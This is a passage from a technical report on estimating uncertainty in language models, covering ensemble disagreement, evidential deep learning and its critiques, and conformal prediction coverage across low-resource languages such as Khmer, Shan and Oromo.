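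They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For the largest models tested in four public families, R² was between 0.27 and 0.54 for disagreement and between 0.10 and 0.27 for entropy. The probes did worse than either, but were trained on only about 1,150 examples. Among the small byte-level models, entropy predicted better than disagreement at every size.

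So in these larger models, disagreement gave information about missing knowledge that a single model's entropy did not. But the test, like Ahdritz and colleagues' labels, can miss knowledge gaps that the stronger model shares.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagreed more on unusual kinds of text than on web text, sometimes several times more. They tested folk tunes in ABC notation, chemical structures written as strings of characters, records of chess games, and proofs in the programming language Lean. Larger models still disagreed less on these texts. This supports the expectation that models disagree more on OOD input. It doesn't show that disagreement rises as much as the models' errors do, because the irreducible loss of chess games or folk tunes probably differs from that of web pages.

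In the small byte-level models, disagreement changed little once training exceeded 25 bytes per parameter, although an estimate of missing knowledge should fall as data grows. By that point, limited model size may have mattered more than limited data. The test text was of the same kind as the training text, so the result doesn't show how disagreement would change if developers added Shan text to a model that had seen hardly any.

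### Models that share their training

Sharing part of the training makes an ensemble cheaper but less diverse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a small model for a while, then continued training two copies on the same remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully separate training, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

0.857 × f^0.445

where f is the fraction of training that the copies shared. If they separated halfway through, they lost 63% of the disagreement. The formula predicts a loss of 82% when they share the first 90%.

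LoRA reduced disagreement further. When the copies separated after about 63% of training and only small add-ons kept learning, pairs of add-ons disagreed 9 to 18% as much as separately trained models. These experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters and only one pair for each setting, so the exact figures may not hold for large models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also mention a classification study in which LoRA ensembles did well, but that study compared them with models that also shared their pretraining.

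Disagreement between ensemble members can fail to reveal missing knowledge when they all start from the same pretrained model, as LoRA add-ons, dropout runs and Bayesian draws do. This is a serious limitation for low-resource languages, where the gap in knowledge usually comes from pretraining. If the pretrained model learned a wrong meaning for a Shan word, fine-tuning on English science questions is unlikely to make the members disagree about it.

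Rewarding models for disagreeing doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward to the training of one copy, disagreement more than doubled, but the members' average loss also rose, by enough to offset 93 to 106% of the added disagreement. Most of the added disagreement was therefore new error and revealed little about what the original models didn't know.

### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

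Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement collapses as models grow, so ensembles of large models may underestimate their epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch first considers several ensembles, each averaging the predictions of M networks. As M grows, every ensemble's average approaches the same value, the expected prediction of a randomly trained network. The ensembles then agree with one another even if the networks inside them still disagree.

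The total disagreement among all the networks is the sum of two parts:

total = disagreement between ensembles + average disagreement within them

Averaging removes the first part and leaves the second inside each ensemble, where comparing ensembles doesn't reveal it. When predictions differ only slightly, disagreement is roughly proportional to their variance, so the disagreement between ensembles of ten independent networks is about a tenth of that between single networks.

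Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble internally, by averaging over many parts that would give different predictions on their own. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

To test this, Kirsch trained groups of ten networks of various widths to recognize handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which weights to keep, and their disagreement was close to that of a real ensemble of wide networks. As Kirsch acknowledges, this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since the extraction procedure was designed to find networks that differed.

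Lower disagreement didn't necessarily make unfamiliar images harder to detect. In the experiment with digits, AUROC improved slightly as the networks got wider. In another experiment, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions in each group and measured the disagreement between groups. Detection of unfamiliar images slowly worsened as the groups got larger. None of the experiments used language models.

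Both papers find that disagreement falls with model size, but the decline looks gradual in language models. At the exponents Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, a model a thousand times larger would still have between a quarter and nearly 60% of the smaller model's disagreement. A disagreement cutoff chosen for small models is therefore likely to be too high for larger ones.

Kirsch sees a risk that, despite the decline, large models still have uncertainty that disagreement doesn't reveal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that larger models are also missing less knowledge, and that disagreement captures a growing share of what they still lack. Both could be right, since a 14% share leaves most of the missing knowledge undetected.

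### Cost and cheaper alternatives

Lin and colleagues compared the time and memory requirements of several methods with those of ordinary LoRA on the same task. An ensemble of three add-ons took about three times as long to train and to answer, and needed three times the memory during training. Dropout with four runs took about four times as long to answer. Bayesian-LoRA with four draws took 1.2 times as long to train and 2.8 times as long to answer. These figures don't include training the underlying model several times, which a full deep ensemble would require.

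The same computing power could instead train a single larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of the same total size or training compute. On ordinary web text, most ensembles predicted worse than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. On the music, chemistry, chess and Lean texts, where members disagreed more, many ensembles predicted better. An ensemble may therefore be a better use of computing power for unfamiliar input than for everyday text.

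A cheaper option is to combine a large model with a small one. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, add their logits together with two fixed weights:

combined logits = α × large model's logits + β × small model's logits

They choose the weights α and β to minimize the log loss on labelled questions. Each weight also works like a temperature, so the method corrects overconfidence and combines the models in one step.

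Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a question has two possible answers. If the large model scores the first answer 4 higher than the second and the small model scores it 2 higher, the combined difference is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. If the small model instead scores the second answer 2 higher, the disagreement lowers the combined difference to 1 and the confidence to 0.73, but the system still chooses the first answer.

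Akturk and colleagues combined versions of Qwen2 with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters into a "duo", which takes roughly a fifth more computation than running the large model alone. Averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error was 8.7 points for the large model, 6.8 for an ensemble of two large models and 2.6 for the duo. Temperature scaling alone reached 3.2, so the small model contributed only a little of the improvement. However, across four pairs of models and six sets of questions, the duo always had a lower log loss than temperature scaling.

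The largest gains in log loss came from pairing a Llama model with a small Qwen model. This may be because models from different families have different gaps in their knowledge, or because this Qwen model was larger than the small Llama model in the comparison. A few hundred labelled questions were enough to fit the weights. As with temperature scaling, weights fitted in English may be wrong for a language in which the small model is much weaker.

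### Ensembles in low-resource languages

None of these five papers tests an ensemble in a low-resource language. The largest ensemble, a pair of 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models that shared their early training, predicted English web text. The LSTM ensembles that Ulmer and colleagues tested on Danish and Finnish in 2022 are more relevant, but they are far smaller than current models and were trained from scratch.

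A useful test would ask separately pretrained models the same questions in English and in a low-resource language such as Shan, then measure how much more they disagree in Shan and how many wrong answers they all share. Different random seeds might be enough to make models disagree about words that appear only a few times in the training text. But if most of the Shan text came from the same faulty translation system, models trained on it could all learn the same mistakes. Adding more models trained on that text would not expose the mistakes, but adding one trained on text by Shan writers might.

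## Can one model report how much evidence it has?

Even a diverse ensemble needs several runs for every question, and its models show no disagreement when they all give 50% because they lack the relevant knowledge. Evidential deep learning is meant to avoid both problems by running a single network once. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Researchers developed it for image classifiers in 2018 and have since adapted it to language models.

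### From evidence to probabilities

Suppose a question has K possible answers. An ordinary network converts its K logits into probabilities with softmax. An evidential network instead converts each logit z into a non-negative amount of evidence, usually with the softplus function log(1 + exp z). Adding 1 to the evidence eₖ for each answer gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

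S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors. For a question with four answers, it describes how plausible it is that the true probabilities are 25% each, or 97% for the first answer and 1% for each of the others, and so on. If all the parameters are 1, every such vector is equally plausible. As S grows, the distribution concentrates around its average, which serves as the prediction:

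pₖ = αₖ / S

The model's belief in answer k is eₖ / S, and its vacuity is K / S. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1, so vacuity is the share of the total that the model doesn't assign to any answer.

The formulas come from counting. Suppose someone draws balls of K colors from an urn, putting each one back, and at first considers every mix of colors equally plausible. After eₖ draws of each color k, their beliefs about the mix should follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters eₖ + 1. An evidential network has no such draws for a given question, so its evidence is an estimate of what the counts would be.

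The table gives three cases with four possible answers.

| Evidence for each answer | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.25 each | 0.1 |
| 36, 0, 0, 0 | 0.925, then 0.025 each | 0.1 |

The first two cases have the same probabilities, but their vacuity differs, which distinguishes ignorance from a question that really has four equally likely outcomes. Softmax can't make this distinction, and neither can comparing two models that both give 25% to every answer.

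Vacuity also depends on the number of possible answers. With ten answers and 36 units of evidence for one of them, S is 46, the top probability is 0.80 and the vacuity is 0.22. The same evidence gave a vacuity of 0.1 with four answers, so vacuity is not comparable between tasks with different numbers of answers.

### Training the network

A common training loss is the squared error, averaged over the probability vectors that the Dirichlet distribution considers plausible:

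loss = Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)]

where yₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The first term is the error of the prediction, and the second is the variance around it. With four answers, the loss is 0.90 if the network gives no evidence, 0.01 if it gives 36 units to the right answer, and 1.81 if it gives them to a wrong one. A bold wrong answer therefore costs about twice as much as admitting ignorance.

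This loss alone doesn't keep evidence low when the network knows nothing. Giving nine units to each of the four answers reduces the loss from 0.90 to 0.77, although the prediction is still 25% each. Training therefore adds a penalty:

λ × KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here α̃ is the list of parameters with the right answer's parameter reset to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the wrong answers have no evidence and grows as they gain evidence.

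The penalty does not apply to evidence for the right answer, so that evidence can grow without limit. Raising that evidence from 36 units to 360 reduces the loss from 0.011 to 0.0001. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) argue that this growth makes evidential language models overconfident.

Networks can also get stuck with too little evidence. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) shows that the functions that keep evidence non-negative can create regions of zero evidence, where the network can't learn from its training examples. With ReLU, for instance, a small change to a negative logit doesn't affect the loss. Softplus reduces the problem because its output is never exactly zero.

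### Three versions for language models

Li and colleagues' own method, IB-EDL, limits the evidence by adding random noise to each answer's logit. The model predicts how much noise to add and computes the evidence from the noisy logits. Training rewards the model for keeping only the information it needs to predict the answer, which discourages very large logits. The method adds less than 2% to the computation.

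A second approach trains one model, the student, to imitate the spread of predictions from a slower teacher. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, used Mistral 7B for both. One of their teachers ran the model on each text with 10 to 20 different prompts, producing one probability vector per prompt. The student learned to output a Dirichlet distribution under which those vectors were likely, so the distribution should indicate little evidence when the vectors vary widely.

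The student was 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher on four text classification tasks, and about as accurate or more accurate. Its ECE was lower than the teacher's on three of them, for example 4 points compared with 19 on sorting Yahoo questions by topic. On YouTube comments, the student's ECE was 10 points and the teacher's was 3. A student with an ordinary softmax output had an ECE of only 1.5 points on the comments.

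Nemani and colleagues also trained the models on Amazon product reviews and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on other text. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the other text from Amazon reviews.

| Unfamiliar text | Teacher's epistemic estimate | Student's epistemic estimate | Student's aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
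| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The student detected film reviews as unfamiliar much better than its teacher did. It can't have learned this from the teacher's predictions, and Nemani and colleagues attribute the advantage to side effects of the training and the Dirichlet output. The student's aleatoric estimate detected the reviews at least as well as its epistemic estimate, so these results don't show that the student separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

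A simpler explanation for the perfect score on Yahoo questions is that they have ten possible topics, while the Amazon reviews are only positive or negative. With two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.69 in the units Nemani and colleagues used, but the student's total uncertainty on Yahoo questions averaged 2.16.

The third method converts an already trained model. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) train a small network that takes the model's last hidden state as input and outputs a positive number, which multiplies all the logits. The scaled logits then provide the evidence. The number differs from question to question, but the scaling never changes the order of the answers, so the conversion hardly affects accuracy.

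Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with OpenBookQA science questions as the familiar input and questions on mathematics, computer science and health as the unfamiliar input. The converted model answered 89% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned with the evidential loss and 82% for Li and colleagues' method.

Chun and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well different scores identified the unfamiliar questions. A perfect result is 100, and chance is the percentage of familiar questions in the test. The converted model's epistemic estimates scored 90 and 91, while its top probability scored 92 and the ordinary model's top probability scored 90. On a second dataset, of reading comprehension questions, the epistemic estimates scored below the ordinary model's top probability. Total evidence was also worse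 than the top probability at identifying right answers on both datasets. The conversion helped somewhat, but the evidence added little useful information beyond an ordinary confidence score.

### Does vacuity detect unfamiliar questions?

Li and colleagues reported that, for Llama3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, vacuity distinguished questions in other datasets from OpenBookQA questions with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.95. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) found that much of this separation came from an inconsistent number of answer options. In the main test, Li and colleagues' code counted four options for OpenBookQA and five for the other datasets. Two of those datasets, the easy and hard parts of the ARC science exam collection, almost always have four.

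With four answers and S = 40, vacuity is 0.1. Counting a fifth answer without changing S raises it to 0.125, so every unfamiliar question appears 25% more uncertain even though the model's output is the same. The original code also included the model's evidence for the letter E, which changed S as well.

McNamara repeated the training using Li and colleagues' code and computed the AUROC of vacuity, first with five answers for the unfamiliar questions and then with four.

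| Unfamiliar questions | Standard method, five answers | Standard method, four answers | IB-EDL, five answers | IB-EDL, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| ARC, easy | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Common sense | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so McNamara left out those whose right answer was the fifth. For mathematics, the original code correctly used four answers, and McNamara added the five-answer version for comparison.

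With the same number of answers, vacuity was only a little better than chance on the first three sets. That may partly be because they resemble OpenBookQA, as both ARC sets consist of school science questions. Mathematics differs more, and vacuity detected it fairly well. But these figures come from one training run per method, and with McNamara's own code IB-EDL reached only 0.72 on mathematics.

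McNamara also proves that adding an answer without evidence to both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions leaves the AUROC unchanged. In one test with the standard method, the AUROC stayed at 0.58 whether all questions had four, five or eight answers. It rose to 0.93 when only the unfamiliar questions had eight answers.

The mistake is older than Li and colleagues' work and also appears in the code for C-LoRA, the Bayesian method discussed above. McNamara criticizes the use of vacuity as a detector, but this criticism doesn't undermine the evidence that IB-EDL improves calibration.

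### Does the evidence grow with the data?

If vacuity measured epistemic uncertainty, it would fall as a model trained on more examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a broad class of training losses it doesn't have to. They show that several of these losses, which had different justifications, all push the network towards a fixed target. For a common version based on log loss, the target is

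αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

where ηₖ is the true probability of answer k and λ is the weight of the penalty, which in this version also covers the right answer. The true probabilities add up to 1, so S is K + 1/λ for every familiar question.

Suppose λ is 1/36, which gives the 36 units of evidence in the earlier example. If a question's answer is always the first of four, the target parameters are 37, 1, 1 and 1. If the answer is the first or the second equally often, the target parameters are 19, 19, 1 and 1. S is 40 in both cases, so vacuity is 0.1 whether the network trained on a thousand examples or a billion. The researcher sets the amount of evidence by choosing λ.

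The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the target, so Shen and colleagues also trained networks on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with the training setting λ, although aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data and shouldn't depend on that setting.

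The squared-error loss with a full penalty also has a fixed target, but that target has no simple formula. When the penalty leaves out the right answer, as in Li and colleagues' description, the evidence for that answer can keep growing. It then reflects how long and how intensively the network was trained, so it doesn't measure the amount of data either.

Most of these losses set a target for the network's evidence only on inputs like the training data. Some versions also train the network to report little evidence on a second set of unfamiliar examples, but Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from this on real images. The training of an evidential model fine-tuned on English thus doesn't determine whether it will report a lot of evidence or very little on a question in Shan.

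In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare the uncertainty an evidential network reports with how much its predictions for a given input would vary if it were retrained many times on fresh samples of the same size. That variation shows how much a prediction depends on the limited data, and an evidential network should output it without being retrained. Through theoretical analysis and small experiments, the researchers find that it generally doesn't.

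One reason is that some losses depend only on the average prediction. The parameters 37, 1, 1 and 1 predict the same probabilities as 370, 10, 10 and 10, so such a loss can't distinguish them, even though S is ten times as large for the second set. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the resulting uncertainty is relative. A higher value for one input than for another may be informative, but the value itself has no clear meaning.

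### Replies to the objection

One reply is that vacuity can be useful without measuring missing knowledge. Detecting unfamiliar input requires only ranking inputs, and Shen and colleagues themselves recommend evidential methods as detectors that need little compute. They found that these methods work much like an existing type of detector based on the overall size of the logits. In a supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of their method are mostly empirical. They add that multiplying the logits by one number may be enough only because evidential training is limited.

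This defense depends on how well vacuity ranks inputs, and the results for language models are mixed so far. McNamara's corrected figures are good only for mathematics, and in Chun and colleagues' tests, the top probability did about as well as vacuity.

Another reply, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, May 2026), gives the evidence a Bayesian interpretation. It treats the evidence as counts that the network estimates for each input and uses to update a prior belief, as in the urn example. Vacuity then measures "distributional uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the answers' probabilities, taking the network's parameters as given. Uncertainty about the parameters themselves is separate, and a single network leaves it out.

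Liu and colleagues tested this on increasingly noisy images. Vacuity followed two other measures of distributional uncertainty, while ensemble disagreement behaved differently. The first result isn't very surprising, because all three measures come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink as S grows. Their interpretation makes the method more coherent, but they accept the objection's main point, that vacuity doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data. By this report's definition, vacuity isn't epistemic uncertainty, because more data doesn't reliably reduce it.

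As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty then falls with more data, and in their image tests the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar input and errors. The final network still runs quickly, but the method takes as much computation to train as an ensemble. Nemani and colleagues use the same idea with a teacher ensemble that needs less computation, but its members share all of their pretraining and therefore most of their gaps in knowledge.

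### Comparing evidence with real counts

In a small enough experiment, researchers can count how much evidence the training data contains for each input. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, trained tiny models to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The training text has about a million characters, so Wang could count how often each eight-character string occurred. The models output S separately from the probabilities, so they could make a confident prediction while reporting little evidence.

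Ordinary evidential training didn't use this freedom. After Wang controlled for confidence, the correlation between S and the true count was 0.001. Wang then trained a model to match the counts for 80% of the strings and tested it on the rest, where the correlation was 0.20. When two strings had nearly the same prediction and confidence but very different counts, the model assigned more evidence to the more frequent one 82% of the time.

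With the counts, the model also learned to recognize strings that were missing from the training text. Its vacuity detected them with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for ordinary evidential training and 0.49 for the entropy of a standard model. A network can therefore learn to report how familiar its input is if it is given the right labels.

This didn't help it find its errors. Wang ranked the predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate as the system accepted more of them. The average was 0.28 when ranking by entropy and 0.52 when ranking by vacuity. The model was wrong 52% of the time overall, so ranking by vacuity was about as useful as a random order. More than half of the errors were on strings that had occurred in training, many of which can continue in several ways.

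### Open vocabularies and low-resource languages

All the language-model methods above except Wang's chose from a short list of answers or categories. Chun and colleagues, for instance, considered only the tokens A, B, C and D, because the full vocabulary would have made the results hard to interpret. A model that writes its own answer chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Adding 1 for every token then outweighs the evidence. With 36 units of evidence for one token, its probability is only 0.04% and vacuity is above 0.999.

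Wang gives a general limit for the usual formula:

top probability ≤ 1 − (K − 1) / S

A model can give one answer a probability of 99% only if S is at least 300 with four possible answers, or about 10 million with 100,000 possible tokens. It therefore can't be 99% confident on little evidence. Using a constant smaller than 1, or a separate output for S as in Wang's experiment, weakens this link between confidence and evidence. But as that experiment shows, the network still needs a training signal to learn what S should mean.

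Longer answers add another difficulty. Li and colleagues suggest treating a sequence as a series of one-token predictions, which gives a separate vacuity for each token. But *Canali* has two valid translations that begin with different tokens, and a single translation can have many wordings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that, because of this variety, methods for a fixed set of outputs don't carry over directly to text. Averaging over tokens would also bring back the length effects seen with token probabilities, particularly in languages such as Odia that need many tokens.

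Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, start from sampled answers instead of a fixed list. Ordinary semantic entropy is zero if ten samples all have the same meaning, even though an eleventh might differ. Their method is meant to account for meanings the model could produce that don't appear in the sample.

None of these studies tested a low-resource language. The text experiments all used English, and the others used images or artificial data. Belebele would be a convenient first test, since its questions have the same number of options in every language. The test should check whether vacuity is higher for wrong answers than for right ones within Lao, as well as whether it is higher in Lao than in English.

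Distillation may be the easiest of these methods to extend to such languages, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions and needs few labelled answers. Nemani and colleagues used correct labels only to decide when to stop training. Developers could therefore train a student on unlabelled Shan text, but the student could learn about gaps in knowledge only where the teacher's predictions vary.

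## Does conformal prediction keep its guarantee when the language changes?

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses in advance, whereas the methods so far aim to give a reliable confidence score for a single answer. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, and needs only some labelled examples. But its guarantee assumes that those examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution, or at least are exchangeable, and a change of language usually breaks that assumption.

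### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible answer, and a developer has 99 labelled questions that the model did not train on. For a target of 90%, split conformal prediction takes four steps:

1. Score each labelled question by one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off.
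4. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way and return all those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, suppose the score of the new question's true answer is added to the list, which makes 100 scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%. In that case at most 89 of the original scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the set includes the true answer. Ties can only raise the probability.

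The argument requires the 100 questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because a bad model gets a higher cut-off and larger sets.

With n labelled examples and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a 90% target and fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, and the only safe set contains every answer.

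The 90% coverage is an average over questions and possible calibration samples. It isn't guaranteed for hard questions alone, or for one language within a mixture.

### English calibration and Khmer questions

Suppose the 99 questions are in English and the new one is in Khmer. If the model knows little Khmer, the new score is more likely to be near the top of the list than anywhere else, so the first step of the proof fails.

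For example, an English cut-off of 0.60 admits answers with a probability of at least 0.40. If the true answer has a probability below 0.40 on a quarter of Khmer questions, the prediction sets will contain it for 75% of questions instead of 90%. More English examples would only make the English cut-off more precise.

The sets don't necessarily grow when the model is unsure, either. If it gives 25% to each of four answers, none reaches the 0.40 threshold and the set is empty. A developer can notice an empty set, but can't tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right one by looking at the set, because both produce a set of one.

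When the calibration data mixes languages, the coverage guarantee holds only on average across them. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a small classifier, based on counts of words and character sequences, to sort news in 16 African languages by topic. With one cut-off for all languages, set coverage was 90.2% overall but 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. On a second task, judging the sentiment of tweets, set coverage was 77.5% in Oromo and 81.2% in Tigrinya, two languages missing from both the training and the calibration data.

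Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, applied the same method to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's decision model. They used two datasets:

- MASSIVE: requests to a digital assistant, which the model sorts into 59 intents such as setting an alarm. The test had 150 requests, each in 51 languages.
- XNLI: pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 300 pairs in 15 languages.

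With a pooled cut-off, set coverage fell below 90% in 16 of the 51 MASSIVE languages, with a low of 84% in Khmer, and in 7 of the 15 XNLI languages. Coverage was averaged over 200 random splits of the items, with half used for calibration and half for testing.

These shortfalls are smaller than those in Somali and Oromo, and some may be due to chance. With 150 requests per language, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a language measured at 89% may well have a true coverage of 90%. Still, set coverage was also low in Javanese (86%) and Swahili (87%), where the model was much less accurate than in English, and we would expect this pattern if the effect were real.

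### A separate cut-off for each language

The obvious fix is to calibrate separately for each language, using labelled examples in that language. The proof then applies within each language, provided the system identifies the input's language correctly. Vangala and Navya found that this brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% for every language in the news test, without retraining.

For GPT-6 Luna, it also restored average set coverage in every language, but made the sets less equal in usefulness. The table shows MASSIVE results for the languages with the largest changes, plus English and Amharic.

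| Language | Set coverage, pooled cut-off (%) | Sets with one answer (%) | Set coverage, own cut-off (%) | Sets with one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 53 | 91 | 56 |
| Amharic | 89 | 35 | 93 | 20 |
| Khmer | 84 | 30 | 94 | 8 |
| Swahili | 87 | 27 | 95 | 7 |
| Javanese | 86 | 22 | 96 | 5 |

A system that acts only when the prediction set contains a single answer would handle 56% of English requests and 5% of Javanese ones. The gap between English and the lowest language grew from 30 to 51 points on MASSIVE and from 25 to 47 on XNLI. For 61% of Swahili requests, the model's top answer was right but the set contained other answers, so the system would have passed the request to a person.

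Part of the widening on MASSIVE comes from rounding. GPT-6 Luna returns probabilities with two decimals, and in one of the splits, 42 of the 51 separate cut-offs admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. With such a cut-off, a set could contain a single intent only if the other 58 all rounded to zero. The rounding also helps explain why set coverage in Javanese exceeded the target by 6 points. In the worst language, the average set held 21.5 intents, compared with 3.0 in English.

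Yao and colleagues repeated the test with a different score, adaptive prediction sets. This score adds up the probabilities of all the answers the model rates as more likely than the true one, plus a random fraction of the true answer's own probability. With separate cut-offs, English's lead grew only from 30 to 35 points on MASSIVE, but from 27 to 41 on XNLI. The choice of score therefore accounts for much of the effect on MASSIVE, though separate cut-offs widened the gap under both scores.

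### How many labels does each language need?

The guarantee holds even with 20 labelled examples, but only on average over all the samples of 20 a developer might have collected. A developer has only one sample, and its cut-off may be too low or too high. If there are no ties, the actual set coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which gives the following figures for a 90% target.

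| Labelled examples | Score used as the cut-off | Standard deviation of set coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th smallest | 6 |
| 50 | 46th | 4 |
| 99 | 90th | 3 |
| 200 | 181st | 2 |
| 1,000 | 901st | 1 |

With 50 examples, about one sample in 40 would give set coverage below 81%. In Vangala and Navya's own tests, coverage varied by 6 points with 20 examples, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200, which almost exactly matches the theoretical values. They conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough, but that depends on how much a shortfall of several points would matter.

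Small samples also make the sets larger, because k is rounded up. With 20 examples, the classifier passed 17.5% of news articles to a person, compared with 10.9% when it used all the available calibration data.

The labelled examples used for calibration must also resemble the input that the system will receive, even within one language. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on the tweets' official development data and tested on the official test data, set coverage was only 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Coverage returned to 90% when they pooled the data and split it at random. Likewise, calibrating on Khmer news would give no guarantee for Khmer text messages.

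### Valid sets can be uninformative

Prediction sets are valid if they contain the true answer as often as guaranteed, and informative if they rule out wrong answers. Validity alone is easy to achieve. A program that ignores the question could return every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, and its sets would have 90% coverage in any language.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* reports set coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability. The table describes the sets at the 90% target, after a temperature correction.

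| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the options in the set (%) | 63 | 78 | 86 | 89 |
| Sets with one option (%) | 23 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sets with every option (%) | 25 | 40 | 55 | 67 |

Randomly chosen sets would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the Arabic sets from Jais are barely better than chance. Conformal prediction can't make up for a model's lack of knowledge. The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so the difference between the columns isn't due to language alone.

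A conformal method can also meet its coverage target and still often be wrong when it returns a single answer, which is when a system would act on it. Suppose it returns a single answer for 20 of 100 questions and 8 of those answers are wrong, while the sets for the other 80 questions miss the true answer only twice. Coverage is 90%, but 40% of the single answers are wrong. On XNLI, 24% of the single answers in Urdu were wrong, even though Urdu had its own cut-off and its coverage was on target.

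The Oromo tweets are a more extreme case. Vangala and Navya's system guarantees that at most 10% of all inputs will get a wrong automatic label. With the pooled cut-off, it labelled only 9.3% of Oromo tweets, so the guarantee would have held even if every label had been wrong. Of those labels, 33.8% were right, about the same as guessing among three options.

### Reweighting the calibration data

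If a language has no labels, developers may still be able to get some use out of labels from elsewhere. Weighted conformal prediction does this by giving more influence to the calibration examples that resemble the new input. Its weights are

r(x) = frequency of input x in the new source / frequency of x in the old source

In the ordinary method, the 99 labelled questions and the new one each carry 1% of the total weight. The new question's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the combined weight of that score and all lower ones reaches 90%. The weighted version finds the cut-off the same way, but gives each question a weight proportional to r(x).

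The guarantee then holds again if the weights are correct and the relation between an input and its correct answer hasn't changed. A developer can estimate the weights without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs and gives a question a 75% chance of being new, the question's weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

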